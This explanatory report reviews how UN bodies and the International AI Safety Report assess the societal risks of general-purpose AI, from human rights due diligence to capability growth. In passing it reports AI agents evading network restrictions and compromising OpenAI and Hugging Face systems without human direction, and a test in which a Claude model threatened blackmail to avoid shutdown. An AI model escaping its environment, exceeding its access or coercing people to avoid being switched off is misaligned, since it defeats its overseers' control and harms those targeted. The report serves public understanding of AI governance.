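# What international institutions say about the societal risks of general-purpose AI

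## General-purpose AI and the bodies that assess it

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) refers to models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to do so. The best known are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2023, the United Nations (UN), several of its agencies and an expert group backed by about thirty governments have published assessments of the technology's societal risks, meaning possible harms to people, groups or institutions at large, beyond faults that affect a single user. The assessments draw on much of the same research but start from different concerns: human rights violations, capabilities that outpace anyone's ability to control them, or countries that depend on AI but have no say in it.

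### General-purpose and task-specific systems

The broadest UN assessment so far comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a body of 40 experts. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose AI from task-specific AI, which developers design for particular jobs in particular domains. A program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease is task-specific. Its purpose is clear, testers can count the cases it misses, and a hospital can decide whether to use it and who will treat the patients it flags. The Panel finds that task-specific AI brings measurable benefits when the task is well defined, the data exist and institutions can deploy the system deliberately. General-purpose systems offer flexibility but also bring "different governance challenges".

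The flexibility comes from how developers build these systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report), describe how a training algorithm uses very large collections of text, images or other data to adjust a model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between layers of simple processing units. The same trained model can summarise a contract and debug a program, though nobody wrote rules for either task. The Safety Report's list of general-purpose systems covers language models, video generators, robot controllers and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. It includes predictors of this sort because researchers can apply a model of protein structure to other problems, such as finding where small molecules bind. A model's generality therefore depends on how many uses people can find for it, whether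 or not it can hold a conversation.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, and few firms try because of this cost. An AI agent plans and acts towards a goal with little human supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download. Because users can run their own copy, they can adapt the model and keep their data on their own systems, but the developer cannot monitor how they use it or recall it.

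### Why the harms are hard to assign

Clinics use general-purpose AI to cut the time that staff spend on documentation. The Panel also cites a finding that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, which means that people ask about their symptoms using the same systems that draft the paperwork. A wrong answer about chest pain can do far more harm than an error in a draft letter, which staff can correct in a minute. Medical device regulators normally start from the purpose for which the maker sells a product, and a chatbot's maker can truthfully say that it sells a general assistant. Other people use the same model to mark essays, screen job applications or keep themselves company. Education ministries, labour inspectors and data protection authorities can each claim authority over some of these uses, but none of them is in charge of the model itself.

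Having each regulator police the uses of AI in its own field works for many harms, but it works badly for a defect in the model itself, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users whatever the facts. Such a defect can appear in every field at once, and each regulator sees only part of the damage. Regulators also lack information. According to the Panel, companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly receive the results that developers choose to share. Better access to the model would not solve every problem, since the Panel holds that testers must evaluate the deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, all of which change from one use to the next.

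Harm from AI is harder to address when the developer is abroad, as it is for most governments. The Panel reports that in 2025 institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. It gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money in local languages, which a developer's safeguards may not cover. The country where the victims live has little power over the developer, and the developer's own government may never hear of the victims. If the scammers have downloaded an open-weight model, no provider can cut them off.

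AI agents can spread a failure from one organisation to another. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's brief of September 2026, examines an incident at OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel notes that such failures can also cross national borders. Perhaps the best argument for international assessments is that, as the Panel also notes, any one company or government sees too few of these failures to spot every new pattern.

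### The bodies and their mandates

The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) is the UN's main human rights body. The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, tasked it with promoting and protecting all human rights. According to *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, a profile by the policy observatory Digital Watch, OHCHR is also the secretariat for the Human Rights Council and for ten treaty bodies, the committees of independent experts that monitor how states carry out the core human rights treaties. Independent rapporteurs who report to the Council were writing about AI and free expression in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. OHCHR's own B-Tech project now applies the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

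The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, mostly brings people together. It runs the AI for Good summit in Geneva, where it organised an AI Governance Dialogue with 53 UN entities in July 2025. Despite its similar name, the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is a separate forum. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal commentary on EJIL: Talk!, describes it as the first universal forum on AI governance to work under a General Assembly mandate.

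The Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue together in August 2025 and appointed the Panel's members in February 2026. The members serve in a personal capacity. They must submit an annual report to the Assembly and can also produce thematic briefs. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies, one of the Panel's co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country. The first co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of Canada and the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The Panel's mandate excludes military AI. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, by UN News, explains that the Panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy.

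The Safety Report originated separately, at the request of the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. More than 100 experts contribute to it, and Bengio again chairs it. The first edition, published in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For the second edition, in 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the Panel's work. The narrower scope does not mean that they consider privacy risks unimportant.

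Several older institutions study AI within their own fields. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) covers trade and the position of developing countries, the International Labour Organization (ILO) covers work, the World Health Organization (WHO) covers health, UNESCO covers education and culture, and UNICEF covers children. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank cover growth, jobs and public finance. The Panel draws on some of this work, including UNCTAD's count of the countries absent from discussions of AI governance.

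### Four kinds of document

When a newspaper writes that "the UN says" something, its source may be a scientific synthesis, a legal analysis, a convenor's report or an official's statement, and these warrant different kinds of trust.

In a scientific synthesis, experts gather published research and set out where the findings agree, where they conflict and where there is little evidence. The two main examples are the Panel's report and the Safety Report. The ILO's and IMF's studies of jobs are close to syntheses, but they also include their economists' own calculations. A synthesis gets its authority from the competence of its writers and the review of their drafts, and it does not commit any government. The Panel states in its disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the UN and that no member has to endorse every point in it. The Safety Report states that it does not necessarily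 represent the views even of its Chair.

Governments commissioned the Safety Report and their nominees commented on drafts, but that does not mean the governments agree with it. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. The representatives gave technical feedback, but Bengio and colleagues kept full discretion over the content. The report synthesises evidence published before December 2025, so the OpenAI incident came too late to be included.

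In its legal analyses, OHCHR starts instead from the rights that states have already accepted and asks what those rights require of governments and companies that build or use AI. This can lead to demands. In 2021 the High Commissioner urged a ban on every use of AI that cannot comply with international human rights law, and a halt to the sale and use of systems that seriously endanger those rights until proper safeguards are in place, as Digital Watch reports. The Panel's mandate would not have allowed it to make such a demand. The demand's legal force comes from the treaties, which bind the states that ratified them. OHCHR's reading of a treaty is influential, but governments can dispute it because it is not a court judgment. Companies have even more room to dispute it, because the Guiding Principles are not a treaty. Legal analysis can also show that a practice would violate the right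 to privacy without establishing how often the practice occurs.

A convenor's report is the chairs' account of what they heard at a meeting. After ITU's meeting in July 2025, the co-chairs, one from the United Arab Emirates and one from France, set out ten points on AI governance, which they said "reflect the co-chairs' vision" (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). Later that year, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) presented the same points as "Ten Pillars for AI Governance" and proposed them as an input to the UN's Dialogue, though they had gained no new signatories.

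The first Dialogue ended in the same way, with an 18-page Co-Chairs' Summary that the representatives of El Salvador and Estonia released in September 2026. It is not a negotiated text. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists four areas of "emerging convergence" that the Co-Chairs observed, including respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. EJIL: Talk! compared the delegations' statements and found that Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries) had not mentioned human rights. The Summary is therefore not proof that those governments accepted the point, though their silence does not show that they oppose it, and the Co-Chairs may have judged delegations' views correctly. The Co-Chairs acknowledge that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance",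 as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Their successors have the harder job of getting governments to agree on common understandings.

Statements by officials can put a subject on every government's agenda, but they are weak evidence. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, told the Dialogue that reportedly 99 per cent of deepfake content (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) is sexually suggestive and that 96 per cent targets women and girls. The Panel instead gives 99 per cent as the share of deepfake videos that target women and girls. Readers can trace the Panel's figure to the studies in its reference list, and have reason to, because elsewhere in the report the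 Panel makes a similar claim about deepfake pornography only. The speech, as reported, gave no source that readers could check. Officials can also call for action where scientists may not. In the Panel's press release of July 2026, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked all leaders to act "together, and without delay" on the report, in which the Panel had deliberately made no recommendations.

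The wording that governments did agree on is in the resolutions of the UN General Assembly, which set goals and create bodies but leave the assessment of AI to others.

### Main documents, 2023 to 2026

- August 2023: the ILO's *Generative AI and Jobs*
- September 2023: UNESCO's guidance on generative AI in education and research
- November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit
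- January 2024: the IMF's *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*
- January 2024: WHO's guidance on large multi-modal models in health
- May 2024: the OHCHR B-Tech project's taxonomy of human rights harms from generative AI
- September 2024: *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI
- September 2024: the Global Digital Compact, in which UN member states agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue
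- January 2025: the first Safety Report
- April 2025: UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*
- July 2025: the co-chairs' statement from ITU's AI Governance Dialogue
- 26 August 2025: UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, on the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue
- Later in 2025: ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*
- February 2026: the second Safety Report
- 1 July 2026: the Panel's *Preliminary Report*
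- 8 September 2026: the Co-Chairs' Summary of the first Dialogue
- 21 September 2026: the Panel's first thematic brief, on AI agents and loss of control

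## The human rights view: harm as a violation of rights

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and most states have since ratified treaties that make much of it binding law. OHCHR's B-Tech project examined generative AI and concluded that its most significant harms to people are impacts on these rights. A government that accepts this can act without a new theory of AI risk, by asking whose right a system interferes with, who is answerable for that, and what the responsible state or company must do in response.

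This view can lead to a different conclusion than weighing total harms against total benefits. Suppose a bank's model predicts defaults better than its loan officers did, but wrongly turns down many applicants from one ethnic group. The bank and most of its customers gain, and the benefits may well outweigh the harms. For a human rights lawyer, the rejected applicants still have a valid complaint, however much other people gain. Human rights law does allow some weighing. A state may restrict privacy or free expression for a legitimate aim if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. But the state has to justify the restriction, and a few rights, such as freedom from torture, have no exceptions.

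B-Tech also argues that a human rights approach is practical because it gives engineers, regulators and campaigners a shared language and agreed norms, so they don't have to decide anew what counts as harm (Business and Human Rights Centre, *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*).

### Ten rights and ten harms

B-Tech published its *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* in May 2024. It covers ten rights or groups of rights, each shown here with one harm that falls under it.

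| Right | Example of a harm |
|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | A chatbot encourages a distressed user to injure himself. |
| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | A recruiter's model writes weaker summaries of women's applications than of men's. |
| Right to own property | A developer trains an image model on an illustrator's drawings without her permission. |
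| Right to privacy | A model gives a stranger someone's home address, which was in its training data. |
| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | A companion chatbot shifts a lonely user's political views without his noticing. |
| Freedom of expression and access to information | Machine-written articles crowd reliable reporting out of search results. |
| Right to take part in public affairs | A cloned voice of the US president tells voters to skip a primary, as happened in New Hampshire in 2024. |
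| Right to work and to gain a living | A publisher replaces its translators with a model that learned from their translations. |
| Rights of the child | An offender turns a school photograph into abuse imagery. |
| Rights to culture, art and science | Speakers of a small language get poor answers in it and switch to a dominant one. |

How serious each harm is depends on where it happens. An OHCHR specialist interviewed in *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*, by the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), explains that the implications vary with the tool, the sector and the state of the rule of law. For example, a leaked list of people who asked a chatbot about a protest can lead to arrests in one country but only embarrassment in another.

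The ten rights don't all have the same legal standing. The right to own property is in the Universal Declaration but in neither of the two human rights covenants of 1966. Gaps in ratification matter most in the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. China has signed but not ratified the covenant that protects privacy and free expression. The United States has ratified that covenant, but not the one that protects the right to work, nor the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Both governments have other obligations, including their own constitutions and the parts of human rights law that bind every state by custom. Still, the claim that states have already agreed to protect these rights is weaker for these two countries than for most others.

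### What states and companies owe

Treaties bind states, but most generative AI comes from companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address this gap. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted the 31 principles, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies through laws, inspections and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even if local law requires less. Victims should have access to a remedy, which states provide through courts and regulators. A company that has caused or contributed to the harm should also provide a remedy or help to provide one.

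A company meets its responsibility largely through human rights due diligence, the continuing process by which it finds, prevents and accounts for its effects on human rights. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, by the business network BSR, describes a cycle in which the company assesses its actual and potential effects, integrates the findings into its decisions, tracks whether its measures work and communicates the results. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* explains that the right response depends on the company's connection to the harm and its leverage over the others involved. A company that causes a harm should stop. One that contributes to a harm should end its contribution and press the others to change. A company linked to the harm only through a customer or supplier should use what influence it has, and consider ending the relationship if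 that fails.

Few companies can deal with every problem at once, so the Principles include a rule for putting them in order. The most severe harms come first, along with any that delay would make impossible to repair. Severity has three elements:

- Scale: how grave the harm is for the person who suffers it.
- Scope: how many people suffer it, or could.
- Remediability: how far anyone can restore the victims to the position they were in before.

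OHCHR's 2012 interpretive guide to the Principles explains that a harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. Only risks to people count, so a scandal that would ruin the company but hurt nobody else is excluded.

### The three tests applied to one app

An app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude causes harm that is high in scale. The person pictured loses control over the most intimate kind of image and may face blackmail, harassment at school or the loss of a job. If that person is a child, the image is child sexual abuse material.

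Due diligence covers potential harm, so the scope extends beyond the few victims who have come forward. The app works on any photograph, and anyone with a picture online could be next. The case is worst on remediability, and the damage gets harder to undo with each day of delay. A court can award damages and a platform can delete the file, but neither can recall copies that strangers have saved, and the victim cannot know who has seen them.

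A chatbot that gives a million travellers the wrong departure time for a train causes harm of far larger scope, but a missed train is a minor harm and a refund repairs most of it. The company should fix the chatbot, but it should deal with the app first.

Several parties must act, because the app's maker probably did not build the underlying model. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* examines how companies at each stage of the industry are involved in possible harms and what they could do about them. The maker of this app should withdraw it, since no safeguard can fix a tool whose purpose is to violate people's rights. An app store has no part in making the images but has great leverage, because it can quickly remove the app. The state should prohibit such tools, investigate complaints and give victims a quick way to have images taken down.

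The developer of the underlying model is in a harder position. If it released the weights openly, it has almost no leverage left. Before release, it could have kept sexual images out of the training data or tested how easily others could adapt the model for this use. For general-purpose AI, then, due diligence has to come early, when the developer knows least about what people will do with the model. The severity test also doesn't settle what the developer should give up. Withdrawing a general image model, unlike withdrawing an app built only for this use, would also take it from designers and teachers who harm nobody. Lawyers would turn to proportionality to weigh that loss, and competent lawyers could disagree about the result.

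### States' duties across the life cycle

The High Commissioner's report on human rights and new digital technologies, published on 18 June 2026, focuses on governments rather than companies. Its premise is that states' own obligations have received comparatively little attention and urgently need clarifying, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. Under human rights law, a state must respect rights in its own conduct, for instance when its police use AI; protect people from abuses by others, including companies; and fulfil rights by taking active steps, such as funding an effective regulator.

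OHCHR wants states to carry out human rights impact assessments throughout the life of an AI system, from design to daily use, and to consult the people it may affect. A single check before launch would not be enough, because a general-purpose model changes with each update and a clerk may start using it for decisions that nobody had in mind when the ministry bought it.

The assessments also have to catch systemic and cumulative harms, including those that several AI agents cause together. Suppose one agent summarises benefit claims, a second scores them for fraud and a third decides which families get a home visit, and each makes slightly more mistakes about recent immigrants. An assessor who examines any one agent might reasonably pass it, because no single error is large enough to look like a violation. Yet a family that goes through all three may lose its income and then be visited by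 inspectors. The requirement to catch such harms is perhaps the report's most useful addition to the Guiding Principles, which companies have usually applied to one product or one supplier at a time.

If a state cannot effectively mitigate an AI system's risks in a high-risk setting, OHCHR asks it to apply the precautionary principle and either refrain from deploying the system or prohibit it. These settings include law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military use. Military AI is outside the Panel's mandate, so governments will find guidance on it from OHCHR but not from the Panel.

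The report treats public purchasing as a weak point. A ministry that buys a system may not know how it works, and the vendor may refuse to explain. OHCHR recommends independent impact assessments, continuing monitoring and contract terms that hold the vendor accountable. A year earlier, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights had told the Council that states and businesses should align the purchase and use of AI with the Guiding Principles (the experts' statement is on ReliefWeb, titled *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*). People must also be able to contest decisions made with a system's help, so OHCHR asks states to remove legal barriers to justice, including excessive claims of trade secrecy, and to give oversight bodies the powers and money to investigate.

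Much of this depends on who decides that a risk "cannot be effectively mitigated". A border agency that wants a system has a strong incentive to conclude that training its staff is enough. Independent assessment helps, but the June report is advisory, and a government that ignores it faces little more than criticism at the Council.

### Türk's change of emphasis

For some years human rights organisations were suspicious of warnings of human extinction. In May 2023 more than 350 AI professionals, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amnesty International's *Global companies must act now to ensure responsible artificial intelligence* (2023) called this a "brutal double irony", because the people warning about the technology were building it and had the power to make it safe.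 Amnesty pointed them to the existing due diligence process.

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer who has been High Commissioner since October 2022, long raised similar concerns. His July 2025 speech, *Our rights are a blueprint to help manage rapidly evolving technologies* (Türk, 2025), listed privacy and the job market first among the risks. In November 2025, he told a UN forum on business and human rights that AI without safeguards could become a "modern-day Frankenstein's monster". He was warning about unaccountable companies. Just before that phrase, in a passage also reproduced in MEXC's *UN human rights chief warns of AI misuse and corporate power*, he spoke of corporate power that in some cases outweighs whole national economies and that leads to abuse if the law does not constrain it. As examples of progress, he cited court rulings in Brazil, Thailand, the United Kingdom and elsewhere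 that companies can be liable for human rights abuses (UN News, 2025).

He used the image again in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, this time to talk about developers who lack a deep grasp of basic ethical principles. When asked there about the rapid spread of AI, he named inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest risk to human rights (UN News, 2026).

Seven months later, Türk (2026) raised a new concern in *HRC63*, his statement opening the Human Rights Council's session on 7 September. He said he agreed with people inside the industry who fear that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". In his view, an AI system is "too powerful" if it breaks out of a test environment or resorts to blackmail to avoid being switched off. He called for "cast iron guarantees" on safety and security.

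Türk's two examples are not equally strong. The escape refers to real events, and his spokeswoman cited the Hugging Face incident of that summer. The blackmail appears to refer to tests that Anthropic published in 2025, in which a Claude model in a fictional office threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. Researchers had built the scenario to see whether a model would do this, so the result is useful but doesn't show that a model has blackmailed anyone in ordinary use. Neither example quite supports the conclusion Türk drew from it. A fairly weak model can get out of a badly built test environment, and blackmail is better evidence of what a model will do than of how powerful it is.

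Türk also did not elaborate on the danger in his speech, according to a Reuters report in The Nightly, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose 'existential risk'*. His spokeswoman spoke of failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, which would be disasters but fall well short of the end of humanity. A week later, in an open letter to states and AI developers dated 14 September, he wrote of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives", which could refer to either such failures or the end of humanity.

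In the week between, two people at Anthropic had spoken publicly about AI risk. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction, and on 12 September the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI firms to pace their progress so that safeguards could keep up. Türk had spoken on 7 September, so the resignation cannot explain his change of emphasis, though it surely helped the letter attract readers.

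The speech and the letter together contain these requests, the letter's as reported in UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks': Türk* (2026) and in an AFP story, The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026):

- **Countries that host frontier AI companies** should make those companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, verify what their AI can do, and hold them accountable if they act irresponsibly.
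- **China and the United States**, as the leading hosts, should align their approaches so that companies gain nothing from looser rules in one of them.
- **Host countries and countries in the AI supply chain** should come together around agreed red lines, meaning limits on what AI may do or be used for, whatever the benefit.
- **All UN member states** should build a consensus on AI governance through multilateral institutions and protect human rights in the face of AI's risks.
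- **AI companies** should take the steps within their own control to reduce risks and work together far more closely on security. They should also join states in multilateral forums to plan the governance of frontier models under human rights law.

In the speech, Türk also called for independent verification but did not say who should do it. His letter welcomed Amodei's proposal, although it described self-regulation as "nowhere near sufficient".

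Mandatory due diligence comes directly from OHCHR's earlier work. Türk has added incident reporting, capability checks and red lines on dangerous models to his programme, while keeping everything already in it. These additions have been more typical of people who study frontier AI. The letter lists life, food, privacy, health and security as rights under threat, but of these only privacy appears under its own name in the 2024 taxonomy. Türk still holds that people should judge AI's risks and governance primarily by their effect on human rights.

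Other parts of the human rights movement have moved in the same direction. In September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The two camps remain separate, though. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four open letters on AI. One, on human rights, came from a project that his own organisation helps to lead and had 84 signatories, mostly from outside the rich countries. Another had 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. Both letters called for stronger oversight and blamed competition for the pace of development, but he found few names in common across the four letters.

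### Harms that have no victims yet

A human rights complaint is normally brought by someone who says their rights were violated. A woman shown in a faked photograph can go to court, and a family that lost its benefits can appeal. Nobody can yet bring a case about a loss of control over AI, and if the most severe form of it happened, nobody would be able to bring one afterwards.

Human rights law can address harms that have not yet happened. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted the right to life as requiring states to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats. Under this interpretation, a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The Committee applied it to climate change and weapons of mass destruction. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies' due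 diligence should also cover potential harms, and companies should prevent them.

The severity test also covers catastrophe. Human extinction would be as grave as a harm can be, would affect everyone, and would leave nobody to compensate. OHCHR's interpretive guide adds that a low probability does not offset the high severity of a potential harm. Türk was therefore still within his own framework when he spoke of existential risk, and it may be odd that OHCHR took so long to raise it.

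If a low probability never offsets an extreme harm, any catastrophe that someone can describe, however far-fetched, will outrank the app that makes fake nude images of schoolgirls. Limiting the duty to "foreseeable" harms is the obvious way to exclude implausible ones, but human rights law has no method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. OHCHR depends on scientists for that estimate, and if they disagree, the legal duty will be equally uncertain.

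Climate cases suggest how far courts might go. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated the rights of members of an association of older women by doing too little about global warming. It held that the four women who had also sued as individuals did not qualify as victims, but let the association bring the claim on its members' behalf. So judges can adapt the idea of a victim when a danger is widespread and still growing. But the judges in this case had decades of temperature records and a national emissions target to measure Switzerland against, while a court hearing a claim about loss of control of AI would have a handful of incidents and some laboratory tests.

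Due diligence relies on consulting the people at risk, who often know things that the company does not, such as which neighbourhood the police already over-patrol. This consultation is also less useful when everyone is at risk, including people not yet born. If the damage is irreversible, remedy is impossible and only prevention is left. Incident reports and capability checks make sense for such risks because they could warn a government before the damage is done.

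The June report only partly addresses this problem. Its precautionary rule concerns settings where a state might deploy AI, such as borders and welfare offices, but OpenAI's agents escaped during training and testing, before any such deployment decision. Impact assessments over the whole life cycle would in principle cover that stage, but only if states can send competent assessors into the company, and few states have any.

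Red lines on AI's capabilities are also difficult to define. The EU's existing bans apply to uses of AI, not to its capabilities, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Human rights groups have mostly thought of red lines in the same way. At a session that OHCHR co-hosted, participants called for prohibitions or moratoriums on AI incompatible with human dignity, and wanted affected communities to help draw the lines, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. Someone who has lived under police face recognition can say a lot about where that line should go, but is unlikely to know at what point a model becomes able to evade its developers. A ban on "too powerful" AI would need a numerical threshold or a test, and Türk offered neither.

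Some lawyers doubt that the existing rights are enough. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer, has proposed seven principles for a future international AI bill of human rights, starting with non-binding norms. There is a precedent for new rights, since the General Assembly recognised a right to a clean and healthy environment as recently as 2022. But negotiations could take years and give governments a reason to wait. The Institute for Human Rights and Business raises a more immediate problem in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asking what leverage anyone has when a major AI company declines to take part. A new right would not provide that leverage, and existing rights don't either unless the company's home state chooses to act.

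Unlike capability tests, human rights law provides a check on the measures taken against frontier risks. A government that feared AI-assisted bioweapons could order companies to scan every conversation and report suspicious users to the police. That might stop an attack, but it would also expose millions of people who had asked an innocent question about a virus. Under human rights law, the government would have to show that no less intrusive measure would work.

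## The scientific view: capabilities are outrunning control

Courts and human rights offices have to ask scientists whether a danger from AI is foreseeable. The Safety Report, published in February 2026, and the Panel's *Preliminary Report*, published that July, are expert syntheses that try to answer this question. Both conclude that companies are improving what their models can do faster than anyone is improving the means to test and control them.

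### Three classes of risk in the Safety Report

Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl, of the French research institute Inria, led a writing team of more than 30 under Bengio. Their senior advisers ranged from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who takes the risk of human extinction seriously, to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of such forecasts. Reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta commented on drafts.

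Bengio and colleagues sort the risks by how the harm comes about. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in unintended ways. Systemic risks arise because so many people and firms use AI, even if they all mean well and the systems work. The table summarizes what Bengio and colleagues found.

| Class | Risk | Main finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
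| Misuse | Fake content and crime | Cheap tools let people without technical skill make convincing fakes for fraud and sexual abuse. | Many documented cases, few figures on how common they are |
| Misuse | Influence and manipulation | AI changes people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do. | Strong in experiments, thin outside them |
| Misuse | Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. | Strong on use, weak on whether AI has made attacks more frequent |
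| Misuse | Biological and chemical weapons | Models give expert-level advice on laboratory problems. | Strong on knowledge, weak on whether a novice could make a weapon |
| Malfunction | Unreliability | No combination of methods makes models reliable enough for critical uses. | Strong for single models, limited for groups of agents |
| Malfunction | Loss of control | Models show early signs of the relevant abilities, below the level needed. | Laboratory studies and theory, with experts far apart |
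| Systemic | Labour markets | AI will probably automate many cognitive tasks. | Early and mixed |
| Systemic | Human autonomy | Reliance on AI can weaken skills and critical thinking. | Early, with few long-term studies |

Effects are often clearer in experiments than in ordinary life. In one study of 1,242 people, talking with a model shifted beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking with another person. But a propagandist has to reach an audience first, and people have more reason to keep a political belief than a guess about trivia. When AI companies investigated influence operations that had used their models, they found little sign that many people had shared the material.

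Some of the figures need careful reading. Bengio and colleagues write in their summary that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They explain in the chapter on cyberattacks that these vulnerabilities had been planted by the organisers of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The agent also found some that nobody had planted, which is a real achievement, but nobody knows what share of those it missed.

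The chapter's main reassurance was that nobody had reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish without human help. Later evidence has weakened that reassurance. According to the Panel, new models in spring 2026 found many unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers on their own in only a few weeks of testing. One model also used publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel to build reliable ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine. Finding and exploiting flaws are only parts of an attack, but in the incident at OpenAI that summer, agents compromised real systems with no human directing the individual steps.

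It is hard to measure how much a model adds to what a determined person could do towards making a biological weapon with a search engine. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model and another with only the internet, and researchers compare the results. Early studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and tested models that companies soon replaced. A later study found that a model without safeguards gave substantial help. Because weapons treaties and security laws rule out tests involving actual weapons work, researchers mostly use harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

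Knowledge tests give more striking results. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. But someone who knows why a procedure failed may still be unable to obtain a dangerous pathogen or handle it safely.

The risk to human autonomy is perhaps the least familiar of the systemic risks. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Too few studies have followed people long enough to show whether such losses last.

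### How fast capabilities are growing

Both publications rely on a measure from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers assembled 170 software and research tasks, from quick bug fixes to features that take days to build, and established how long each takes a human professional. They then gave the tasks to AI agents to find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In 2025 the best agents succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human professional about two and a half hours, though an agent may need only minutes for the same task.

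The length of task an agent can complete drops from two and a half hours to about half an hour if it has to succeed four times out of five, and few firms would accept unsupervised software that fails one time in five. Unlike most real work, the tasks also come with complete information and require no coordination with colleagues.

Bengio and colleagues report that this task length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Panel gives a range of four to seven months, and the newer data it charts show the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 since October 2024. In a year, the task length grows a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four. Going from half an hour to an eight-hour working day takes four doublings, which is 28 months at the slower rate and 16 at the faster. By December 2026 leading agents often finished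 software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, although "often" is a looser standard than four times out of five.

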